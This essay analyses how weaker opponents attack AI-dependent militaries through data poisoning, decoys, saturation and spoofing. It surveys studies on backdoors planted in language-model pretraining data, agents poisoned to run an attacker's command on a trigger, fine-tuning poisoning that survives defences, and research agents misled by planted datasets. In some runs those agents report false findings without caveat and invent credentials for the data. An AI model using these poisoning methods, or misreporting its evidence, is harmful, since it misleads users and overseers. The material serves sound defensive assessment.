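# Asymmetric strategies against AI-dependent opponents and what they imply for safety

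## How reliance on AI gives a weaker opponent an opening

An asymmetric strategy is a way for a weaker side to avoid its opponent's strengths and make its opponent lose or spend more than it does. If the stronger side uses artificial intelligence to watch, sort information and make decisions, the weaker side can also target the AI. Military writers use the term counter-AI for measures that make an opponent's AI fail or mislead the people who use it. Even without an AI of equal quality, the weaker side could corrupt the data a system learns from, set out dummy vehicles for it to find, send more signals than it can process, or forge a message that it accepts as genuine.

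Using AI exposes an organisation in this way only if it is AI-dependent, meaning that it cannot do a task at the needed speed or scale once its AI system is wrong, overloaded or switched off. A staff that must choose among several hundred candidate targets before noon is probably dependent, while one that uses a language model to polish memos is not. According to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026), the militaries of Russia, China, Israel and the United States are moving towards dependence, and the United States uses a system called Maven for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict.

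Speed explains much of the drift toward reliance on AI. The Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily (2021), printed figures for the time from observing to acting in successive wars: about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003, and close to real time for the armed drones over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The series is rough at best, since a drone that finds and strikes its own target is hardly comparable with an air campaign. The article's author inferred that decisions based on a commander's experience alone now look slow, which matters more than the exact figures. A force that plans around a ten-minute cycle has no slower one to fall back on unless it deliberately keeps one.

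### One observation, from sensor to action

Suppose a drone's thermal camera records a warm object shaped like a howitzer at the edge of a wood. *Sensing* turns the heat into an image, stamped with a time and position that usually come from satellite navigation, and a radio link carries it to a computer. *Classification* assigns a label and a score, using a model that engineers trained on labelled pictures. Other software may combine the result with radar tracks or radio intercepts. *Decision* places the object in a ranked list, often with a recommendation, and a person accepts it, rejects it or asks for another look. *Action* means firing, issuing a warning, sending a second drone or doing nothing, and the results become data for the next round. Soldiers call this loop OODA (observe, orient, decide, act).

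Maven follows this pattern on a large scale. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, the system searches material from satellites, data brokers, military sensors and social media for people and objects of interest. The Pentagon has reportedly used AI in Iran to recommend hundreds of targets, locate and rank them, and evaluate whether targeting them is legal. Tools that turn large volumes of data into recommendations for commanders are called decision support systems. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that their errors can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human remains formally in control.

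Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that commanders keep formal authority while algorithms increasingly determine which information they see, which targets come first and which courses of action look feasible in the time available. Before an officer looks at a possible target, software has already selected which objects appear on the screen. Pfaff (2026), in the US military monograph *Fighting with Data*, argues more broadly that AI spreads thinking across people, data, models, interfaces and institutions. This gives an attacker several points to target. An attacker who cannot reach the model can still corrupt its input data or exploit automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

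Four channels of attack follow from the links they hit.

| Channel | Link it hits | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data, ready-made models, stores of reference material | Outputs are wrong later, often long after the corruption |
| Deception | The sensor, the classifier or the person reading the result | Real things look false, or false things look real |
| Saturation | Computing power, reviewers' time, the stock of responses | Answers come late or not at all |
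| Spoofing | Signals and messages passing between the links | A receiver accepts a false position, track or instruction as genuine |

A backdoor is a planted fault that stays hidden until a particular input appears, and poisoning is one way to plant it. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misreads it, which makes it a form of deception. Jamming drowns out a signal so that nobody can receive it, whereas spoofing supplies false information.

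Poisoning happens further from the victim than the other attacks do. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, points out that the user may never see the original manipulation and meets its effects later, in a search result or a model's output. An officer who doubts a model's "howitzer" label can inspect the picture it labeled, but not the many thousands of training pictures from which it learned the label.

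Deception, by contrast, happens in the open and can return information to the deceiver. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) recounts a fake radio call for help near Pokrovsk in January 2025. The call pretended to come from a trench, and the Ukrainian side did not know who held it. Two minutes later, a drone's camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out to check. Maurin argues that deception now targets the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. He judges a ruse by whether the adversary spends more on it than the deceiver does and whether the deceiver gains freedom of action. The first test is a form of the exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to answer an attack divided by what the attack cost. However, the radio call deceived people, and Maurin presents the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result. He also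 runs a company that makes decoys.

### Two kinds of error, and what an attacker has to know

A false positive is an alarm about a target that is not there, and a false negative is a missed target. Reducing one kind of error increases the other. If the staff lowers the score an object needs to trigger an alert, the system misses fewer howitzers but mistakes more tractors for them.

A weaker opponent can use decoys to create more false alerts than staff can examine, so that they miss real targets even though the AI model has not changed. Suppose 1,000 objects are in view and 10 are howitzers. The classifier flags nine of the howitzers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 objects, or about 50. The staff can examine 60 alerts a day, so they can check all 59. The opponent then sets out 40 dummy guns, and the classifier flags 36 of them. The staff receive 95 alerts and leave 35 unexamined.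 If they examine alerts in no particular order, they will miss about three of the nine real guns that the classifier flagged.

Even a single false positive can matter. CNN Indonesia's *Ini Bahaya AI, Nyaris Bikin AS & China Perang Gegara Laporan Palsu!* (2026) describes a false intelligence report, prepared with AI's help, that nearly led the US military to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that a US special operations leader has warned of the same danger from deliberate deception, which AI makes easier and which could raise the chance of a large conflict.

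How much an attacker can do depends partly on access. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its design and weights, and can calculate where it will go wrong. A black-box attacker has only some of its inputs and outputs, or not even those. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from a US special operations conference in 2019, explains that an adversary who observes enough of a system's inputs and outputs can deduce what the algorithm does. A targeting system reveals its outputs whenever it is used, since anyone under fire can see what the guns shoot at. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it only for a while, and an organisation that builds on a model whose weights are public should assume white-box access from the start. A dummy gun requires neither kind of access, because it only has to resemble a gun.

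### The assessor's first step

An assessor should begin by listing the decisions that rest on AI rather than the AI products, because one product may support a dozen decisions with very different consequences. For each decision, the assessor records what happens if the output is wrong in either direction, what happens if it is late, and what the organisation would do without it. The entries below are illustrations.

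| Decision | If wrong | If late | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this object a howitzer? | Wasted fire and a revealed position, or a gun that keeps firing | The gun has moved | An analyst checks the image against a different kind of sensor |
| Which of 300 candidate targets comes first? | The staff spends the day on the wrong ones | Yesterday's order stands | Officers rank a much shorter list by hand |
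| Which network alerts need a person? | An intruder passes as routine, or the team chases noise | The intruder gains hours | Fixed rules, and fewer services online |
| Which spare parts should the depot order? | Shortages or surplus | Little harm for some weeks | Last year's orders |

The case in the last row may involve the most elaborate model of the four, but it is the least exposed because people have weeks to notice an error. Exposure is greatest where an error would do serious harm, there is little time to catch it, and the fallback is weak.

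People usually trust fallbacks for AI systems more than they should. A second drone that runs the same classifier will make the same mistake, and a manual procedure that nobody has practised for two years is unlikely to work. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, summarise an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, that describes officers who rely too much on automated systems and would be at risk if those systems failed. Some fallbacks protect communication links but not the judgement of the people or systems that use them. For example, Chinascope, which summarises Chinese-language media, reports that a People's Daily article of January 2026 recommended redundant communication links and mobile monitoring stations against AI-powered electronic warfare.

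Some outputs are also easier to check than others. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* observes that operators can, at least in principle, verify a classifier's identification of an enemy vehicle and retrain the model if it proves faulty. Language models used for intelligence analysis and planning are harder to check, because an assessment of what the enemy intends can't be quickly compared with the facts as a vehicle identification can. An inventory should list the two kinds of output separately, even when one screen displays both.

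### The Chinese doctrine: data, algorithms, computing power

The fullest public scheme for attacking an opponent's AI comes from China, and it grew out of a scheme for building AI. In February 2020 an article in PLA Daily (2020) called for superiority in data, computing power and algorithms to strengthen each step of the OODA loop. It contrasted older wars, with a "human in the loop", with future wars that have "data in the loop". Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, for the news site Defense One, describe a May 2025 article in the same newspaper that divides counter-AI operations into attacks on the same three things and says that attacking all three at once is the most reliable approach. Morris and colleagues list what seems to be the original article, by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, dated 20 May 2025.

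Counter-data operations include corrupted examples, junk data, and physical measures that change how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Counter-algorithm operations exploit weaknesses in the model with inputs designed to confuse it. Operations against computing power include physical and cyber strikes on data centres and floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up processing.

The division is useful to an assessor but slightly misleading. The "data" heading groups poisoning with decoys, although poisoning corrupts a data store months in advance, decoys are put in front of a sensor on the day, and a defence against one does little about the other. Forged signals and human reviewers have no headings of their own, although Chinese writers discuss reviewers elsewhere and want commanders trained to overrule their own AI.

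Singer and Graham open with an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. At night the Blue Force fired on what it took for Red's artillery, and the batteries appeared to be destroyed. When Blue began to move to avoid return fire, exercise control halted the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. Red's commander explained that Red had used decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which reproduced the signatures of units and troops, to mislead Blue's AI-assisted targeting. Each false positive wasted Blue's ammunition and revealed the position of the gun that fired.

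The story is good evidence that the Chinese military rehearses this kind of trap, but weaker evidence about AI. The Defense One article gives no date for the exercise, and the explanation comes from the winning commander. The article also doesn't distinguish the errors of Blue's software from those of Blue's officers, and human gunners have fired at dummy guns too.

A similar caution applies to the doctrine as a whole. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals linked to the Chinese military. They warn that such writing may not represent practice. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the OODA loop, and no concrete applications.

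They also found that Chinese military authors worry about backdoors in their own systems, fake signals, maps and videos that would deceive their AI, and AI mistakes so unlike human ones that users would overlook them. Two professors at the PLA Army Engineering University, cited as Kang and Li (2025), expect attacks on computing centres and power plants. If they are the Kang and Li who wrote the May article, the targets it lists for attack are also ones they think China needs to protect.

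China has reason to worry, because it is becoming AI-dependent itself. Its forces have not fought a major conflict since 1979, and FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) describes how they are turning to AI wargames, predictive models and algorithmic planning as a substitute for combat experience. The procurement requests studied in CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* include many for technology to detect American ships and submarines. China's military says AI will not replace commanders, but in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts it can keep that promise. A writer in PLA Daily (May 2020) had already warned that algorithms remain fragile when fed poisoned data, and that human supervision might weaken or disappear.

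### American writing, and who counts as weaker

American officials were discussing the same idea in public by 2019. "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform," said Mike Kramer, of a Pentagon office for countering improvised threats, at a conference covered by Breaking Defense. He argued that an attacker can exploit a robotic tank's electronic weak points long before the tank comes within range of an anti-tank weapon. Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University used a diagram called the AI stack, in which planning depends on models, models on machine learning, and learning on data and computing power. Its creator meant it as a guide to building AI systems, but Shaneman used it to show how to attack them. He said the whole system collapses if an attacker disturbs any single layer.

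This claim is stronger than the Chinese one. If striking one layer is enough, an attacker has little need to strike all three, and a defender who secures only two has gained almost nothing, but if systems degrade gradually, protecting each layer has some value. Neither source includes measurements, and which case applies probably depends on the system, which is another reason to take an inventory before buying a defence.

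The Chinese literature also has more official standing than the American. The Chinese triad appeared in the military's own newspaper, and exercises like Zhurihe are consistent with it, while the open American proposals are mostly arguments by individuals. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for a doctrine that would blunt Chinese systems through their language models, their hardware and their leaders' biases. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues on legal and strategic grounds for covertly poisoning adversaries' AI, and adds that the United States must expect the same against its own systems. The government programmes that Singer and Graham name, such as TrojAI for detecting backdoors, are defensive. The lack of public information is little evidence of what the United States plans in secret.

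Analysts disagree about whether AI helps the side that hides or the side that seeks. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that it helps the hider. A force knows its own equipment thoroughly and can use that knowledge to design fakes, while the seeker works from noisy and possibly false data. The seeker must also rely on assumptions to combine reports from many sensors, and wrong assumptions lead to wrong conclusions however capable the AI is. That last argument does not depend on the quality of classifiers, which have improved enormously since 2019. However, Geist and Blumenthal also cite historical evidence that deception diverts resources from direct attack and is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an essay on Chinese wargaming published in a Taiwanese navy journal, 張 fears that AI can help China fill gaps in its picture of the situation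 and so defeat the concealment on which Taiwan's navy has relied. The essay recommends countering this AI with contaminated data and tactical decoys.

China appears in this literature both as the challenger planning against American AI and as the stronger power whose AI a smaller neighbour hopes to confuse. A state can therefore be the weaker side in one contest and the stronger side in another. Australia's case is more about money. An essay in The Forge, on the Australian defence department's website, compares an Australian technology fund of $0.5 billion over a decade with American military research spending on AI of perhaps $0.8 to $2.5 billion a year, and concludes that Australia should specialise in undermining other countries' AI. But the United States, with the largest budget in the comparison, also has advocates of counter-AI, so an assessor should not treat an opponent's budget,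 large or small, as evidence of safety.

### Autonomy and opacity

An AI system's autonomy is easy to confuse with its opacity. Autonomy is the share of a decision, such as choosing a target, that a machine completes without a person. Opacity is how hard it is to find out how a system reaches its outputs. A naval mine that explodes at a set magnetic signal is fully autonomous but hardly opaque. A language model that drafts an intelligence summary has little autonomy if an officer must sign the summary, even though the model is very opaque.

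Opacity protects a system from opponents by keeping a black-box attacker from gaining white-box access. It also makes the system harder to check for overseers, meaning anyone entitled to check or stop it, such as a commander, auditor, court or legislature. But an agency can show a model to a cleared auditor and still hide it from the enemy, so a system that is opaque to opponents need not be opaque to overseers.

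The people best placed to judge a model may not know what it is doing. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) quotes an official at an AI company who worried most that the firm had never validated its model for compiling target lists. Anthropic learned only afterwards that its tools had helped to plan the American raid into Venezuela in January 2026. Suppliers have knowledge that an overseer needs, but they are not overseers themselves unless a law or contract gives them that role.

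In 2019, Shaneman advised continually adjusting a model's internal weights so that an adversary cannot study a fixed target. This makes sense against the adversary, but it also means that the model in use is no longer the one an auditor approved. Assessing any defence against counter-AI requires asking whether it increases autonomy, by giving machines decisions that people used to make, and whether it increases opacity to the overseer as well as to the opponent. A faster automatic response to saturation mainly affects autonomy, while concealing a model or its data mainly affects opacity.

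## Judging exposure to poisoned data

Poisoned data can reach a system while its model is learning or while the model is in use. Suppose a ministry's analysts put questions about foreign armies to an AI assistant. Its model learned from a large part of the public web, and a supplier then tuned it on several thousand sample answers. The assistant also searches a library of reports and the open internet for each question and writes its answer from what it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A false report in the training data alters the model itself, and deleting the report afterwards does not undo the damage. If the report is in the library instead, it affects only the answers that draw on it, and removing it prevents further errors, although briefings that analysts have already written stay wrong.

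Either way, the attacker supplies false content that the system treats as fact. Instructions hidden in a document count as spoofing because they are closer to forged orders: the model follows them as if its user had typed them.

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, distinguish poisoning meant to degrade a model's performance from poisoning meant to plant a hidden weakness, such as a backdoor. Degradation is easier to catch. If a detector stops recognising a whole class of vehicle, ordinary testing will show it, as Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO. A model with a backdoor passes the same tests because it behaves normally until the trigger appears. But the attacker usually needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and once to put the trigger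 in front of the model.

| What the attacker corrupts | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Web text for a model's first training | A place to publish that crawlers visit, and text that survives the developer's filters |
| Sample answers for later tuning | A role as supplier, contractor or employee of the developer |
| A ready-made model | A site where others download models, or a chance to alter the file on its way |
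| Pictures of military equipment | Control over the dataset, or over how the equipment looks when someone photographs it |
| A library or website that the system searches | Permission to add documents, or a page that the search will find |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, imagine an army that puts a distinctive marking on its armoured vehicles in peacetime and removes it in war. A recogniser trained on the peacetime pictures could then miss the vehicles. Their example is hypothetical, but a defender who relies on pictures the opponent expected it to take should count the opponent among those who can write to the dataset.

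Public datasets can be cheap to corrupt. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that corrupting 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60. Some image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses, so an image can be replaced after the compilers have approved it. Ready-made models carry a cruder risk, which is ordinary malware. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 models containing it turned up in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that others were still appearing a year later. This fits their wider argument that breaking into the computers around a model is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature.

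### How much poison it takes

The best-known measurement comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random places. They wanted the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase and write normally otherwise, because this backdoor is harmless and easy to measure.

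The score was how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how improbable each successive piece of a text is, and a rise of 50 means that a reader would notice the text becoming incoherent. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size ended their training with a rise of more than 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times what the attack used. Developers therefore cannot assume that a larger dataset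 weakens the attack.

*TraceGuard* (2026) proposes a filter for poisoned collections of images and text. According to the paper, for a small set of poisoned samples to succeed, they must push the model toward the same behaviour, strongly enough together to outweigh a far larger clean collection. A filter can look for this shared effect.

The result is narrower than its reputation suggests. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the team planted a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers have always found it harder to get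 their text into the training data than to write enough of it. Anthropic sells models and has a reason to be reassuring, but other researchers have since quantified how hard it is to get text into the training data.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text in the public comments under a web page ends up in a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

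P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated posting, although website owners would be more likely to notice posting on that scale. The team simulated the comments rather than posting them and tested only one public filtering process, so the figure for a large commercial developer could be higher or lower. The same method gave a different result for advertisements. Most of their text never reaches the training set because it is missing from the crawler's stored copy of the page.

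### Whether the poison survives tuning

Follow-up experiments in 2026 disagree about how much of the effect of poisoning survives later training on clean data. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data poisoned with text that favoured one company over a rival, then tuned them on clean data. In the largest model, with 0.1 per cent of the training text poisoned, the preference for the favoured company was 19 points above that of a clean model before tuning and 2.6 points above it afterwards. Larger models kept less of the effect, which suggests that scale helps the defender. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

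In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, again with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, then tuned them on clean data into agents that type commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the agents did so on 13, 52 and 93 per cent of test prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With the other kind of trigger, the largest agent did so on 10.5 per cent of prompts.

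The results most likely differ because the teams planted different things. A general preference for one company over another may fade as the model learns from ordinary conversations, but a link between one cue and one command probably never comes up in clean tuning data, so the tuning doesn't correct it. Both teams also used models far smaller than commercial ones, so neither trend is a reliable guide to models a hundred times the size.

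The figure of 93 per cent comes from an experiment with about half a million poisoned documents, a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, so it does not mean that 250 documents can take over an agent. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, still ten times the number in the 2025 study, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. That result comes from a single training run with the weaker kind of trigger. The rate is low, but an attacker who wants control of one machine needs to succeed only once.

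Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning, which is the more troubling finding for an overseer. The poisoned agents scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger. The poisoned documents that were harder to filter out also worked better. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's commands before they run is a more practical defence than trying to guarantee clean data.

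The number of poisoned documents does not always determine whether an attack succeeds. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned the sample answers used for fine-tuning so that models came to favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. Success depended on the percentage of answers that were poisoned, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including a filter that had a full description of the attack and a process in which another model rewrote every answer. Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed the preference, though less often when it depended on a trigger.

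In most of these tests, however, every answer in the dataset came from the attacker's model. This setup resembles an attack by a dishonest supplier more than one by a stranger who slips a few documents onto the web. An organisation that buys tuning data should therefore give more weight to who made it than to how well it was filtered.

### Poisoned pictures

The little evidence on military image recognition is more comforting. Liezenga and colleagues built a small dataset of military and civilian vehicle pictures and poisoned it with visible patches. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial part of the data, which made them doubt its practical use. Existing methods for detecting the poisoned pictures, whether designed for poisoning or borrowed from factory inspection, did poorly.

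The team therefore built its own detector around an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds unfamiliar material less accurately than familiar material, so a large error in one slice of a picture is a reason to inspect that picture. The method needs only the dataset, so a buyer can run it without access to the supplier's model, and the network can learn from non-military pictures. The detector separated clean from poisoned pictures better than the alternatives and used less time and memory.

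An assessor should be cautious about generalising from this result, because the dataset was small and a person looking at the images would notice the patches. A detector that finds patches may miss attacks that change only the labels or spread slight changes over the whole image. The paper calls for large, representative military datasets before anyone draws firm conclusions. Government programmes such as TrojAI instead look for backdoors in the finished model, which helps when the buyer never sees the data.

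Artists have made the widest public use of slight, spread-out changes to data. Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from the University of Chicago, alter a picture's pixels so little that a viewer hardly notices. Artists use Glaze to keep image generators from copying their style, and Nightshade to spoil the training of generators that use their pictures without permission. In 2025 academic researchers presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes in nearly every case and could remove them.

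The artists cannot recall pictures that are already online, so a cleaning tool released later works on all the old copies. Anthropic describes this order of moves as a general advantage for defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poison first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Defenders have this advantage only if they have kept the data.

### When a system looks things up

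Poisoned data that a system finds by searching doesn't have to get past a developer's filters or survive tuning. In July 2026, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested how such data affects AI research agents (*Distributed Denial of Science*). They took genuine datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and altered them to support a false conclusion. They placed the altered versions on data-sharing sites, in private storage that only their test agents could reach. They then gave three widely used agents, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, research questions that mentioned no dataset.

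The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84 per cent of 450 runs. They reported false findings without any caveat in 50 per cent of runs, and with a caveat or some suspicion in another 10 per cent. They flagged a problem in 6 per cent of runs, and usually attributed it to poor method. The direction of the falsehood made no measurable difference. Some agents claimed credentials for the poisoned data that it did not have, such as pre-registration, and some questioned the genuine dataset instead.

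The attack failed in about 41 per cent of runs, but this figure seems to overstate the agents' resistance. Of roughly 183 failures, 71 occurred because the agent never downloaded the poisoned data. An agent fully recognised deliberate manipulation in only four runs. In the remaining hundred or so, the agent had the data but did not use it or drew nothing false from it, often because it judged the data unsuitable for the question.

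Some agents missed the poisoned dataset because they searched with a single broad word and got too many other results. Others used so many search terms that they excluded it. They avoided it by luck, which would not protect them against an opponent who learned to rank higher in the search results, and a better search tool would make them more likely to find the poisoned data.

More critical instructions seemed to help. With the longest and most sceptical version of the question, the share of runs with a false conclusion fell from 61 to 27 per cent, while the share that downloaded the data fell from 91 to 77 per cent. Fewer downloads alone would have reduced false conclusions to about 52 per cent, so most of the improvement came from agents that downloaded the data and then discarded it. But the agents became no better at noticing manipulation, which they flagged in 3 per cent of runs with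 the shortest question and 6 per cent with the most sceptical, a difference that could be chance.

A structured check worked much better. In a second set of runs, the researchers told the agents to look for publications that used each dataset, signs of genuine use, odd statistics, disagreement with related datasets, and possible manipulation. No run then ended in a false conclusion without a caveat. The agents flagged the poisoned data in 77 per cent of runs, but wrongly rejected genuine data in three runs. Disagreement with other datasets was the most informative sign. When the agents were told only to act as rigorous scientists, 17 per cent of runs still ended in false findings without a caveat.

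These figures may overstate how well both the attack and the defence work. The agents were told to start with a search tool that the researchers had built, so the 84 per cent figure does not predict results on the open internet. The topics were social questions on which experts disagree, where a surprising result raises less suspicion than it would in physics. The audit, meanwhile, was tested only on poisoned data that nobody had designed to pass it.

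A private library is harder to poison because the attacker must first get a document into it, but neither privacy nor size makes it safe. In tests for *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planting three documents per question put the planted text in the top ten search results 94 per cent of the time, and the attack then succeeded against the language model in 69 per cent of cases. In a separate test on a store of five million documents, planted text still reached the top ten 79 per cent of the time. Simple filters for odd wording did not stop the attack. The strongest defence combined several checks on the search results with a limit on how far any single document could influence the answer.

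### The Pravda dispute

Outside the laboratory, the most contested case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, said in early 2025 that the network was filling the internet with Kremlin narratives so that language models would repeat them. *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare* (Mukhina, 2026) reports a similar but broader warning from the head of Ukraine's drone forces that Russia floods chatbots with millions of fake articles.

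Another explanation is that when only one kind of site covers a subject, a chatbot that searches the web will find that kind of site, whatever audience it was intended for. Researchers call such a gap in coverage a data void. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, reports the results of questioning two models on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of their answers. The figure is high partly because the researchers chose subjects with data voids.

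A test by the think tank Demos, which InternetUA also describes, gave a lower figure. Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31 per cent used them without naming their source, and 52 per cent rejected them outright.

The most useful evidence on the dispute is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The share did not rise before the vote. The study infers that the differences came mainly from how the assistants search.

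That counts against a surge of seeding for this election, but a network that publishes heavily all year would not need a surge. The two explanations are also compatible, because one is about what the publisher intends and the other is about how the search works. GDI itself says that adversaries can create voids as well as exploit them. A better test would compare subjects with plenty of reliable coverage to subjects with little. If volume alone can change a chatbot's answers even on well-covered subjects, the case for successful seeding becomes much stronger. None of these studies shows that Pravda's articles have changed a model through its training data.

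The ministry with the AI assistant can act before the answer is known. Its analysts ask about obscure places and minor officials, often in the language of the country concerned, where voids are most likely. The ministry can restrict which sites the assistant searches, exclude known state outlets as GDI suggests, or at least require the assistant to list its sources and indicate when it has found only one.

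### The case for covert poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wrote the Lieber Institute article that argues for poisoning adversaries' AI. He bases his legal argument on Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers covert action abroad and requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He also cites a Defense Department manual on intelligence activities. The manual doesn't define particular cyber techniques, and he reads it as allowing poisoning under proper authority. He argues that planners should follow the principles of the law of armed conflict even in peacetime, though he accepts that those principles are not binding then.

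His concessions weaken the practical case for poisoning. He calls it cheap, yet he says the surest method is a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme, which he also ranks as the most difficult and the riskiest. He expects China and Russia to validate their datasets, look for anomalies and monitor their models, and admits that these layered defences make a sustained operation doubtful. He also thinks the United States is particularly vulnerable to retaliation because it uses open, commercial and foreign data. The United States may therefore lose more than it gains by making poisoning normal.

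Civilian harm is the hardest problem for Conti. He wants the poison to take effect only in clearly defined military situations, but he concedes that corrupted data can make errors more likely without guaranteeing a particular one. A planner who can't predict which errors a targeting model will make can't promise that none of them will harm civilians. Conti thinks an adversary might keep using a damaged system if it still destroyed things, and might then blame the United States for the deaths. Title 50 may determine who can authorise such an operation, but not whether the expected harm would be proportionate.

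The article is one officer's proposal, on a forum that does not endorse what it publishes. It is not evidence that the United States or anyone else has poisoned a military model or used poisoning to sabotage a rival's AI project.

### What an assessor checks

The assessor first establishes where the data came from. For each decision that rests on AI, the assessor asks the supplier which datasets and ready-made models were used to build the system, with versions and dates. Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures or checksums, which are short codes that change whenever a file changes. A matching checksum shows that the file is the one the supplier approved, but not that it was clean when approved. If the supplier can't produce a list of datasets and models, the assessor should treat the origin as unknown and rely more on checks of what the system does.

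The assessor then works out who can write to each source. For a library, that includes staff, contractors, automatic news feeds and any partner organisation that can upload documents. For web text, it may include anybody who can leave a comment. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page saved at different times. A buyer can ask whether the developer does any of these things.

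An assessor needs three figures to interpret a detection result: the share of poisoned documents caught, the share of clean documents wrongly discarded, and the number of poisoned documents the opponent could plausibly plant. A filter that catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents would cut 250 of them to 25, well below the 100 that failed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. If it also discards 1 per cent of clean documents, it would remove 10,000 from every million. But if the opponent had planted 2,500 poisoned documents, 250 would remain. The assessor should also ask what kind of poison the tester used, since a filter that catches gibberish may miss the kind that Draganov and colleagues made.

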